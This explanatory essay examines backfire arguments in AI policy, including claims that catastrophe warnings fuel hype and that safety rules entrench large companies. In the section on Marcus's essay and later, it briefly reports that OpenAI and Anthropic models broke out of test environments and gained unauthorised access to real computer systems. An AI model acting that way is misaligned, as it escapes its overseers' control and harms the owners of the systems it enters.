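# How backfire arguments are used in AI policy disputes and how they could be tested

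## What a backfire claim says, and when its use is strategic or motivated

A backfire claim is a claim that a measure makes the problem it targets worse than it would otherwise have been. Such claims are common in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents of regulation argue that warnings of catastrophe advertise the technology, that safety rules shield the biggest companies from competition, and that American limits on chip sales to China push China to build a better chip industry of its own. Critics of the people most worried about advanced AI argue that those people sped up the race they feared. Any of these claims could be true, but many of those who make them, and many who dismiss them, have money or standing at stake.

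### Backfires and offsets

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, gave a backfire claim a strict meaning. The critic has to show that things got worse on the dimension that the reformers wanted to improve. It is not enough to argue that a policy will fall short of its goal or have unwelcome side effects.

Whether a measure makes things worse should be judged against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Suppose regulators expect 100 harmful incidents next year if they do nothing, and a rule would prevent 40 of them. The rule also makes some operators careless, because they assume that compliance keeps them safe, and their carelessness causes 10 incidents that would not otherwise have happened. The total is 100 − 40 + 10 = 70. Those 10 incidents are an offset, a side effect that cancels part of a measure's benefit without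 reversing it. If the carelessness causes 50 incidents instead, the total is 100 − 40 + 50 = 110, and the rule has backfired. In this example, the rule backfires if carelessness causes more incidents than the 40 the rule prevents.

Operators get careless in both versions of the story, so a critic who describes a believable way for a rule to cause harm hasn't yet shown that the rule backfires. That depends on the size of the effect. Comparing one year with the next isn't enough either, because incidents might have risen or fallen without the rule. If there were 60 incidents last year and 70 this year under the rule, a newspaper could truthfully report that incidents rose after the rule took effect, even though there would have been 100 without it. Incidents could also fall from 150 to 110 under a rule that backfired, if they would have fallen further without it.

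Seat belts are the textbook case. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules lead people to drive more dangerously, and critics have used the idea ever since. Hirschman accepted that belts might cause some accidents but thought it quite unlikely that deaths would rise overall. Later evidence supports that view. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belt use lowered total traffic deaths in the United States, though by much less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for the theory that belts make drivers careless. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added data up to 2019 and found that stronger laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people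 in vehicles. Their estimates for weaker laws were smaller and depended on the choice of statistical model.

Some policies do backfire, as "Scared Straight" programmes did when they took young people into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022), in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, pooled the results of trials and concluded that the programmes increased delinquency compared with doing nothing. The odds of delinquency were still roughly one and a half to two times as high among participants after the reviewers dropped a study with poor randomisation, a study that had lost many participants, or both. The evidence is convincing because random assignment creates a similar group who did not take part, and their outcomes show roughly what would have happened to the participants without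 the programme. Nobody can randomly assign countries to export controls, which is a large part of why backfire claims about AI policy are so hard to settle.

### Hirschman's three theses

Hirschman expanded the lecture into *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which sorts the standard objections to reform into three theses. Perversity is his name for a backfire claim. Futility is the claim that a reform will change nothing that matters, and jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger something else of value.

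The long argument over England's Poor Laws, which gave public relief to the destitute, is an example of the perversity argument. Critics from Defoe to Malthus held that relief rewarded idleness and so produced the poverty it was supposed to cure. In 1834 Parliament acted on that reasoning and made the workhouse the only form of assistance, under conditions harsh enough to deter people from asking for help. According to Hirschman, the results, including divided families and years of protest, were bad enough to discredit the perversity argument in England for decades. Repealing or refusing a measure because of a backfire claim also has consequences, so those who urge it should make the same kind of comparison as the reformers.

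In *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, Shorten (2015) illustrates the futility argument with the "elite theorists" Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Roberto Michels, who maintained that democracy changes outward appearances but not the division between rulers and ruled. In the worked example, the critic who expects about 100 incidents with or without the rule is making a futility argument. The economist Friedrich Hayek's warning that collectivism endangers liberty is the standard example of a jeopardy argument. A critic who makes a jeopardy argument can grant that the reform will achieve its aim and still object to the harm it would do to something else.

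Readers can easily mistake one thesis for another. Hirschman's best-known example of perversity was Edmund Burke, who predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy. In *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, the political theorist John Dunn (1991) objected that Burke was mainly arguing from jeopardy, because he warned that rebuilding the state on democratic lines would destroy existing civil rights.

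The same confusion arises over AI. A safety law might reduce accidents but also leave fewer companies in the market. Whether that is a backfire depends on how the law's goal is described. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, observes that jeopardy starts to look like perversity once the goal is as broad as social welfare. For example, a measure that gets people to eat less may leave them thinner but sadder. It is sensible to judge a measure by the goal its sponsors stated, and to keep that goal fixed. Fewer competitors would then be a harmful side effect of a law against accidents, possibly a serious one, and a backfire only if the law was meant to limit the power of large companies.

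Hirschman began the book as a polemic against conservatives, but while writing it he noticed that reformers had matching habits of argument. He summarised these in a later essay for The American Prospect. Reformers say that disaster will follow unless society acts at once, that history is on their side, and that all good reforms support one another, so nothing worthwhile has to be given up. He thought reformers could most easily do without the argument from impending disaster. People who warn of catastrophe from AI rely on it heavily, so Hirschman's suspicion applies to them as much as to opponents who predict a backfire, but it does not refute either group.

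Hirschman advised reformers to take the three objections seriously and look for damage their own proposals might do, up to a point. When American policymakers considered deducting child support from absent fathers' wages, someone circulated a long memo listing ways the scheme could go wrong, such as fathers pressing for abortions, taking undeclared jobs, or vanishing to another state under a new identity. Hirschman commented that being able to imagine such reactions is very little evidence of how common they will be. A reformer who insists on ruling out every such possibility will never act.

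### Why a stock objection can still be true

Hirschman claimed that opponents of reform constantly appeal to perverse effects, and that such effects are much rarer than the appeals. He documented the first claim at length but offered less support for the second. Part of that support was his own study of a 1936 Colombian land law. Most local accounts held that the law had led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to turn into owners. After going through the historical record, Hirschman concluded that critics had defamed the law and that it had produced several useful results.

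He also expected backfires to be rare in general, because governments make most policy in small, repeated steps that let officials notice and correct mistakes. That is plausible for unemployment benefits but less reassuring for AI, where many measures are the first of their kind and the technology may have changed before anyone has measured their effects.

Sunstein took up the question three decades later with better evidence, most of it about "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding anything or changing the costs much. Of the many nudges researchers have tested, some have large effects, more have modest ones, some have none, and a few do the opposite of what their designers wanted. Automatic enrolment in pension plans may be one of these few, an example Sunstein takes from the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes. It brings in more savers, but if the default contribution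 is only 3 percent of pay, people who would have chosen a higher rate may stay at the default. In a hypothetical workforce with equal pay, 50 workers saving 8 percent put away more in total than 90 workers saving 3 percent.

Sunstein concludes that evidence sometimes supports each of the three theses, but that people often assert them without any, and that they should be tested. He is also wary of critics who call a measure futile because it solves only a small part of a large problem. An anti-smoking initiative that saves 1,000 lives a year is well worth having, even though it barely changes the number of Americans who die from smoking each year, which is around 480,000.

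Sunstein is harder on what he calls the argument from distraction, that a weak reform uses up the attention a strong one needs. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein had made this argument about nudges, and they took corporate support for weak reforms as a clue that such reforms fail. Sunstein replied that it is risky to judge a reform by whether companies like it, and that nobody can rerun history without the nudge to see what would have replaced it. Both points are good, but Sunstein co-wrote the book that made nudging famous, and his second point also applies to his own suggestion that a nudge may prepare the ground for stronger rules. As he concedes, that suggestion has no firmer proof.

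The familiarity of an objection is mostly evidence about the people who raise it. Someone who predicted that every social programme of the past century would backfire would have been wrong often, but right about Scared Straight. A poor track record for this type of claim is only a reason to start out doubtful. Each case depends on whether the measure causes more harm than it prevents.

### Sincere, strategic and motivated claims

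An executive at a chip company might say that export controls will strengthen Chinese rivals. The executive may have reached this view by weighing the evidence fairly. Or the executive may say it because it helps the company keep a market. This is strategic use, which means making a claim because it serves one's aims, whether or not one believes it. The executive may also sincerely believe the claim, but partly out of a wish for it to be true, having looked for flaws in every study that favoured the controls and accepted every study that did not. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning and have studied it in many experiments.

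Sincere, strategic and motivated uses of a backfire claim can overlap. A person can believe a claim on good grounds and also make it before a Senate committee because it is useful there. Shorten criticises Hirschman for neglecting the middle ground and treating opponents of reform as calculating tacticians who pick whichever thesis will persuade. In Shorten's view, people who argue for a living persuade themselves as well as their audience. Sunstein interprets the whole tradition similarly, arguing that some people find it easy to believe a reform will fail because the thought delights them.

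It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone's use of a backfire argument is strategic or motivated. Strong evidence of strategic use would be internal documents that contradict a company's public statements, or a company suddenly dropping the argument once it stopped being convenient. Motivated reasoning is harder to detect because the speaker says the same thing in private. The best sign of it is that the speaker is hostile to one side's studies but accepts the other side's without scrutiny. Safety advocates, the people and organisations trying to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, are open to the same suspicion, because it is comfortable for them to think that everyone who accuses them of doing harm is a lobbyist.

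### The genetic fallacy

Even if the executive were speaking purely for commercial advantage, that would not make the claim about export controls false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study found that voters would otherwise reject her. Her cynical reason has no bearing on whether the position is right.

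Klement distinguishes unreliable sources from "anti-reliable" ones. A magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable, yet it is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from one removes a reason to hold it but gives no reason to hold the opposite. Only an anti-reliable source, one that is wrong more often than right, would give such a reason, and these sources are rare. A lobbyist who would make the same speech whether or not it was true is much like the toy, and the speech is not evidence for or against what it claims.

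The origin of a belief still matters when there is little direct evidence to judge it by. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) argues that the psychology behind belief in God would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible direct evidence for God, but that without such evidence it is fair to ask where the belief came from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic AI safety advocates, reached a similar position in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that is no reason to doubt it now, because experiments have since confirmed it. When no such evidence exists, Yudkowsky thinks it reasonable to distrust people who have bad motives and no arguments independent of their own authority. He warns readers to be most suspicious of judging a belief by its origin when they already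 dislike the belief.

Most backfire claims about AI have some evidence behind them, but seldom enough to make the speaker's interests irrelevant. When the speaker has a stake in the outcome, how much to discount the claim depends on how likely the speaker would have been to make it if it were false.

### The parties

Six groups do most of the arguing. The table gives a rough idea of what each has at stake.

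| Party | Who they are | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Revenue, freedom to build, and a reputation for responsibility |
| Chip sellers | Firms that supply the processors AI runs on, above all Nvidia | Access to customers, including customers in China |
| Investors | Venture capital firms and others that fund AI companies | The value of their holdings, in start-ups or in established firms |
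| Safety advocates | People and organisations, inside or outside AI companies, that seek to reduce catastrophic risk | Influence, donations, jobs, and the belief that their work has helped |
| Critics focused on present harms | Researchers and campaigners concerned with discrimination, surveillance, labour and misuse today | Public attention and a say in what the rules cover |
| Governments | Legislators, regulators and security agencies | Public safety, economic growth and advantage over rival states |

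Alliances among these groups change with the question, so the groups don't divide neatly into one camp that wants restrictions and another that doesn't. Critics focused on present harms often dismiss talk of AI catastrophe as hype, as do some venture capitalists, who want much less regulation than those critics do. Anthropic has argued for tight export controls on advanced chips, while Nvidia, whose chips the industry depends on, has argued against them. The US government restricts chip sales to China while also promoting American AI companies.

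Safety advocates are divided as well. Some work at frontier developers, while others think those companies should stop what they are doing. Some of the people who accuse the safety community of accelerating the race are themselves members of it. A person can also belong to two groups. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded a good deal of research on catastrophic risk from AI and was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

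## The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe fuel hype

Critics who say that warnings of AI catastrophe fuel hype may be making any of three claims. The marketing claim is that companies issue the warnings to sell their products, since software that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth paying for. The acceleration claim is that the warnings, even if sincere, draw money, talent and government interest into AI and so speed up the development the speakers fear. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI already causes.

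Only the acceleration claim is a backfire claim. The marketing claim is about motive, and it could be true even if the warnings had no effect. The distraction claim is about harm to something else, which Hirschman would have called jeopardy. Warnings could make a catastrophe less likely and still leave people worse protected against fraud or discrimination.

### Who makes which claim

The word "criti-hype" comes up often in these disputes. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined it in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents them as a threat. Vinsel was writing before ChatGPT, and his examples included critics who credited social media platforms with enormous power to steer their users. He thought such critics gave the companies free publicity and neglected duller problems. A sincere critic can do both, so the idea is more about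 acceleration and distraction than about marketing.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, made a similar pair of complaints. The first, an acceleration claim, was that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine pushes nations to compete for it, which helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The second, which is close to a distraction claim, was that doomsday talk lets a narrow set of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk while other communities are left out.

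The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put more emphasis on distraction. They would rather people talked about surveillance, working conditions and discrimination than about AI catastrophe. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they treat predictions of AI doom and AI utopia as two branches of the same hype, because both describe the systems as far more capable than Bender and Hanna think they are.

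Many AI researchers seem to share those priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. About 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse and 9 percent misinformation, while 5 percent named hype itself.

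Talk of extinction doesn't necessarily crowd out other worries about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to make protecting workers a priority. Many people therefore want both. But legislators have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other issues in a parliament even if it doesn't do so in people's minds.

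The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the fullest version of the acceleration claim in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). Marcus wants much more work on AI safety, but he criticizes people who announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was almost here. He argues that they hoped to slow AI down but instead gave its makers free publicity. In his account, the companies grew rich on the promise of AGI, which they had yet to deliver, and the White House came to see large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as critical to the nation's survival.

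Marcus's main example is a quarrel between Anthropic and the US government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted the use of the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then signed a contract with OpenAI's Sam Altman that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. He also worries that people who have heard the alarm too often may ignore it when real AGI arrives.

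Parts of the essay are now out of date. Marcus reprints a list of failings from the summer of 2025, in which he struggled to find any domain where language models acted without human help. Huamani (2026) recounts in *'Gambling with our lives'* that a year later OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents make it harder to argue that the people giving the warnings were overselling AI. But the acceleration claim doesn't depend on overselling, because an accurate warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful should interest a general or an investor at least as much as an exaggerated one.

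Two other critics joined the argument in September 2026. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, granted that AI has real dangers but suggested that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) proposed a different backfire that doesn't depend on hype, in which fear of superintelligence leads to policy decisions that make AI more secretive and more concentrated in a few hands.

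Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the opposite complaint about the warnings. On 5 October 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, he wrote to Amodei to object to an "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno could not see how Amodei could ask Americans to put their savings into Anthropic while telling them that its product might lead to their extinction. He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and wanted to hear more about how the technology could defend the country.

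Moreno's letter is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are marketing, because warnings of extinction make poor advertising if they frighten investors. But Moreno also says that investors were discussing a valuation of Anthropic close to $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue, so the warnings can't have frightened them very much. The high valuation doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors either, since they could have invested because they liked the products.

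The marketing claim circulates more as a suspicion than as a worked-out argument. Huamani reports that sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful. Some of the people spreading this suspicion also have a stake in the dispute. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation have been amplifying the idea that safety warnings are a ploy. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise AI risk and deserve scepticism too.

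### Do experts outside the companies share the worry?

Ten days after Moreno's letter, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026) tried to refute the marketing claim in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander is a party to the dispute. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the dangers of advanced AI, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and one of the people he cites in support. He considers three versions of the supposed plot, in which companies want to make their products look powerful, to shift newspaper coverage from plagiarism and water use to extinction, or to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that only a few big firms can satisfy. He thinks all three are clearly false.

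He begins with experts who don't work for AI companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 percent or higher. About 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the latest in a series that has run since 2016.

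How far we can rely on those numbers depends on who answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods covers the 2023 round, which it describes as very similar to the others. The organisers wrote to everyone who had published in six leading venues and whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people. They paid respondents, and the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part. The organisers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the version.

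*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the results for one version, where the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A mean that far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. Alexander's "over half" may reflect growing concern since 2023, or he may have picked the version of the question that draws higher answers. He doesn't specify which version he used.

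AI Impacts has a good answer to the objection that frightened researchers were more likely to reply to its survey. Among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5 percent. Medians were at least 5 percent in both industry and academia. The median was also the same in 2016 as in 2023, and companies were not yet selling chatbots in 2016, so advertising for them can hardly have caused researchers' fears.

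O'Donovan and colleagues still think the series has a flawed design. They object that an organisation focused on existential risk runs it. They also argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of only 4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but they count everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4 percent figure fits the number of responses they analysed.

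The results of the two surveys conflict less than the organisers' views. A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In O'Donovan's survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, which is also compatible with believing there is a small chance of disaster. O'Donovan's results do undermine any suggestion that most researchers treat extinction as their chief concern. But Alexander's argument requires only that many people with nothing to sell take the danger seriously, which they do.

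The individuals Alexander cites are more mixed evidence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both turned to warning the public in 2023. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had only just left Google, so he is a better example of someone who gave up an affiliation than of someone who never had one. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried, which counts against the idea that selling AI goes with predicting doom.

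All this is strong evidence against the idea that company publicists made up the danger. Companies could still use the danger for publicity, just as a firm that sells burglar alarms can quote accurate crime figures in its advertisements.

### Were company leaders worried before they had companies?

Amodei's fear of AI is much older than Anthropic. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others argued about strategy for dealing with dangerous AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. By 2017 he was at OpenAI, and he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

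Alexander also draws on *New Yorker* reporting about private disputes inside OpenAI over AI's dangers. Such disputes would be unusual if the people warning of danger had invented it for customers. Amodei hired a policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

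Amodei's record is strong evidence that he didn't adopt the belief to sell Anthropic's products, because he held it eight years before Anthropic existed. It tells us less about how the company uses the belief now. A chief executive who has sincerely worried about AI since 2013 can still let business interests influence when he mentions it and how forcefully. Alexander himself observes that the companies' warnings have recently become more dire, and this happened while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares. But their models had also escaped from test environments that summer, which would alarm a sincere person. The 13-year-old transcripts can't separate these two explanations, but internal records of how the companies planned their statements would help.

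### Would the plot be foolish?

Alexander also argues that such plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Some evidence for this came in the autumn of 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He justified it by pointing out that the people building the technology admit that it could threaten humanity's future. If those warnings were meant as advertising, they became an argument for banning the product. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, concluded from the papers for Anthropic's share offering that the company was worried about its regulatory future.

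People who think AI companies issue warnings to create hype can point to the stock market. Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that the company's newly listed shares jumped on 30 November, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for significant federal regulation. A single day's coincidence is very weak evidence. A serious test would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies across many such statements and exclude days when other news moved the price.

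Lobbying is more informative. *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a report by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a letter from the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that officials drafted a plan in May 2026 for a compulsory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, and made the scheme voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If that account is accurate, it weakens the claim that big companies warn of catastrophe because they want heavy regulation to shut out rivals. But it fits a more modest claim, that warnings earn a company a reputation for candour while its lobbyists limit the regulation those warnings might prompt. The executives may also have had good reasons to object to that particular draft.

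This is the weakest of Alexander's three arguments. Companies sometimes do foolish things, and a strategy that looks foolish for the company as a whole may look clever to the department that runs it. Warnings might attract recruits and business customers this year but lead to hostile legislation the next.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One way to tell whether people believe their warnings is to look at what they give up to make them. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and announced on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, established that he left without shares, because Anthropic's employees receive them only after six months and he had been there for four. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had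 anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

He kept shares in OpenAI, so he might profit a little if warnings of catastrophe helped sell AI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness in front of 100 million people would be a strange way to seek that profit. Kokotajlo had done something similar in 2024, when he left OpenAI and risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a clause barring him from criticising it.

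A warning that costs the speaker money, unlike a paid lobbyist's speech, is at least evidence that the speaker believes it. Coxon also described his former colleagues, insisting in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces that the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that many executives tone down their fears in public to sound sensible. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. That admission is hard to explain as marketing.

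Some critics of the AI industry accept the point. Two days after the resignation, David Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the warnings were more than marketing hype and that the people giving them believed them, but that their belief was no reason for anyone else to share it. He is right that a sacrifice shows conviction but doesn't show that the conviction is correct. It also doesn't show that announcing the conviction does any good.

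### What would test the acceleration claim

Alexander's evidence does little to weaken the acceleration claim, because Marcus never supposed that the people he criticises were lying. If anything, sincerity makes the mechanism more plausible, since investors discount what they suspect is a sales pitch but may believe in the technology's power when they see a researcher give up a fortune. Amodei's long record of worry doesn't weaken the claim either, because some people who feared AI early went on to found the companies now racing to build it.

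However, Marcus doesn't prove the claim, which requires that warnings changed what investors and officials believed. An obvious alternative explanation is that they used the products or saw the revenue. President Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. That fits what *Nature*'s editors predicted in 2023, but Trump would have had reason to compete with China over a valuable technology even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

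Warnings have also produced pressure to restrain AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. After Coxon resigned, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same safety bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). In a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These responses may not slow AI development, but an account of the effects of warnings has to include them.

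Several kinds of evidence would support the acceleration claim:

- Investment memos or government briefings from the time that give warnings of catastrophe as a reason to put money into AI or to race a rival.
- Rises in funding, military spending or job applications after prominent warnings that didn't coincide with a new product.
- Experiments in which investors or officials who read a warning become keener to fund AI than similar people who read a plain description of what it can do.

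It would count against the claim if the memos cited only revenue and performance, if investment rose after product releases but not after warnings, or if readers of warnings mostly came to favour restraint. The effect of Coxon's resignation would be hard to isolate, even though it was sudden and news of it reached many people, because several AI chief executives called for a slowdown within days and two very large share offerings were on the way.

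Even clear proof that warnings attract money wouldn't be enough to show a backfire. Warnings backfire only if they speed up dangerous systems more than the laws and safety measures they inspire delay them, and nobody has measured either effect. Suppose that warnings bring these systems forward by three months, while the laws and safety measures delay them by six. The acceleration then offsets part of the delay, but the world still gains three months. If the delay is only one month, the systems arrive two months sooner than they would have without the warnings, which is a backfire.

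## The claim that AI rules entrench the largest companies

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules help the companies they are meant to restrain. Big companies can afford the lawyers, auditors and test engineers that the rules demand. Start-ups can't, so the big companies have fewer rivals. This strengthening of established companies against smaller or newer ones is called entrenchment. It is a backfire only if the law was meant to limit the power of large companies, as some safety advocates hope AI laws will.

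### Fixed costs, thresholds and licences

Suppose a rule requires testing, paperwork and outside audits that cost every AI company $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 50 percent and would probably close or never open.

Something like this has happened in social media. After Mississippi passed a law requiring platforms to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and its rival Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson describes the case in *Law Proofing the Future* and takes it as a sign that laws written for a new technology tend to protect the companies that already dominate it.

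Legislators can remove most of the burden by exempting small firms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a federal framework proposed in June 2026, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. The smallest company covered under the revenue test would pay $5 million out of $500 million, or 1 percent. That is still twenty times the share that the $10 billion company pays, but it is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford to train such a model.

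A licence can restrict entry even when applying costs little, because a company can't sell its model until an official approves it. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and waits six months for approval would spend $120 million before its first sale, while an established rival in the same queue could keep selling last year's model. A size threshold doesn't solve this, since a start-up that hopes to overtake the leaders must eventually build a model above it. Officials also have more discretion under a licensing system, and the established company probably knows them already and may have helped write the tests.

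### Capture, and Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler gave this suspicion its classic form in 1971. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it mostly benefits them, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. A government can keep newcomers out by law, which no company can do alone, and Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. Dickinson adds the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why voters put up with this. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each company in the industry but costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting.

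Regulatory capture doesn't always entrench the largest companies. An industry may use its influence to get weak rules, which benefit large companies without affecting small ones.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why both idealists and profiteers so often support regulation. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it gave them one day a week without legal competitors. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the moral argument.

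The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believe AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and so protected them from start-ups and free, openly shared models. He thought some apparent Baptists were paid to play the part, and that the bootleggers usually get what they want. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he stands to gain if legislators believe him.

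Yandle's theory helps to explain how a law gets passed, but not whether the law works. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drinking even though it makes bootleggers richer. The theory also doesn't show who would profit from a rule in a new dispute. Bootleggers plainly profited from the Sunday ban, but it takes evidence to show that a particular AI rule would hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself.

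### David Sacks and Anthropic

The best-known accusation of this kind came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X that the company was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

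Clark called the attack perplexing. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and would have preferred a single federal standard, but had supported California's AI transparency law only because Congress was slow to act. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

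Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back the Californian law, though OpenAI said afterwards that it could accept it. If the big companies had expected the law to shut out competitors, more of them would presumably have supported it. But one company can seek regulatory capture alone, and the law required little new from Anthropic, whose endorsement said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. A newcomer would have to develop those practices from scratch, but only once it had grown too large for the exemptions.

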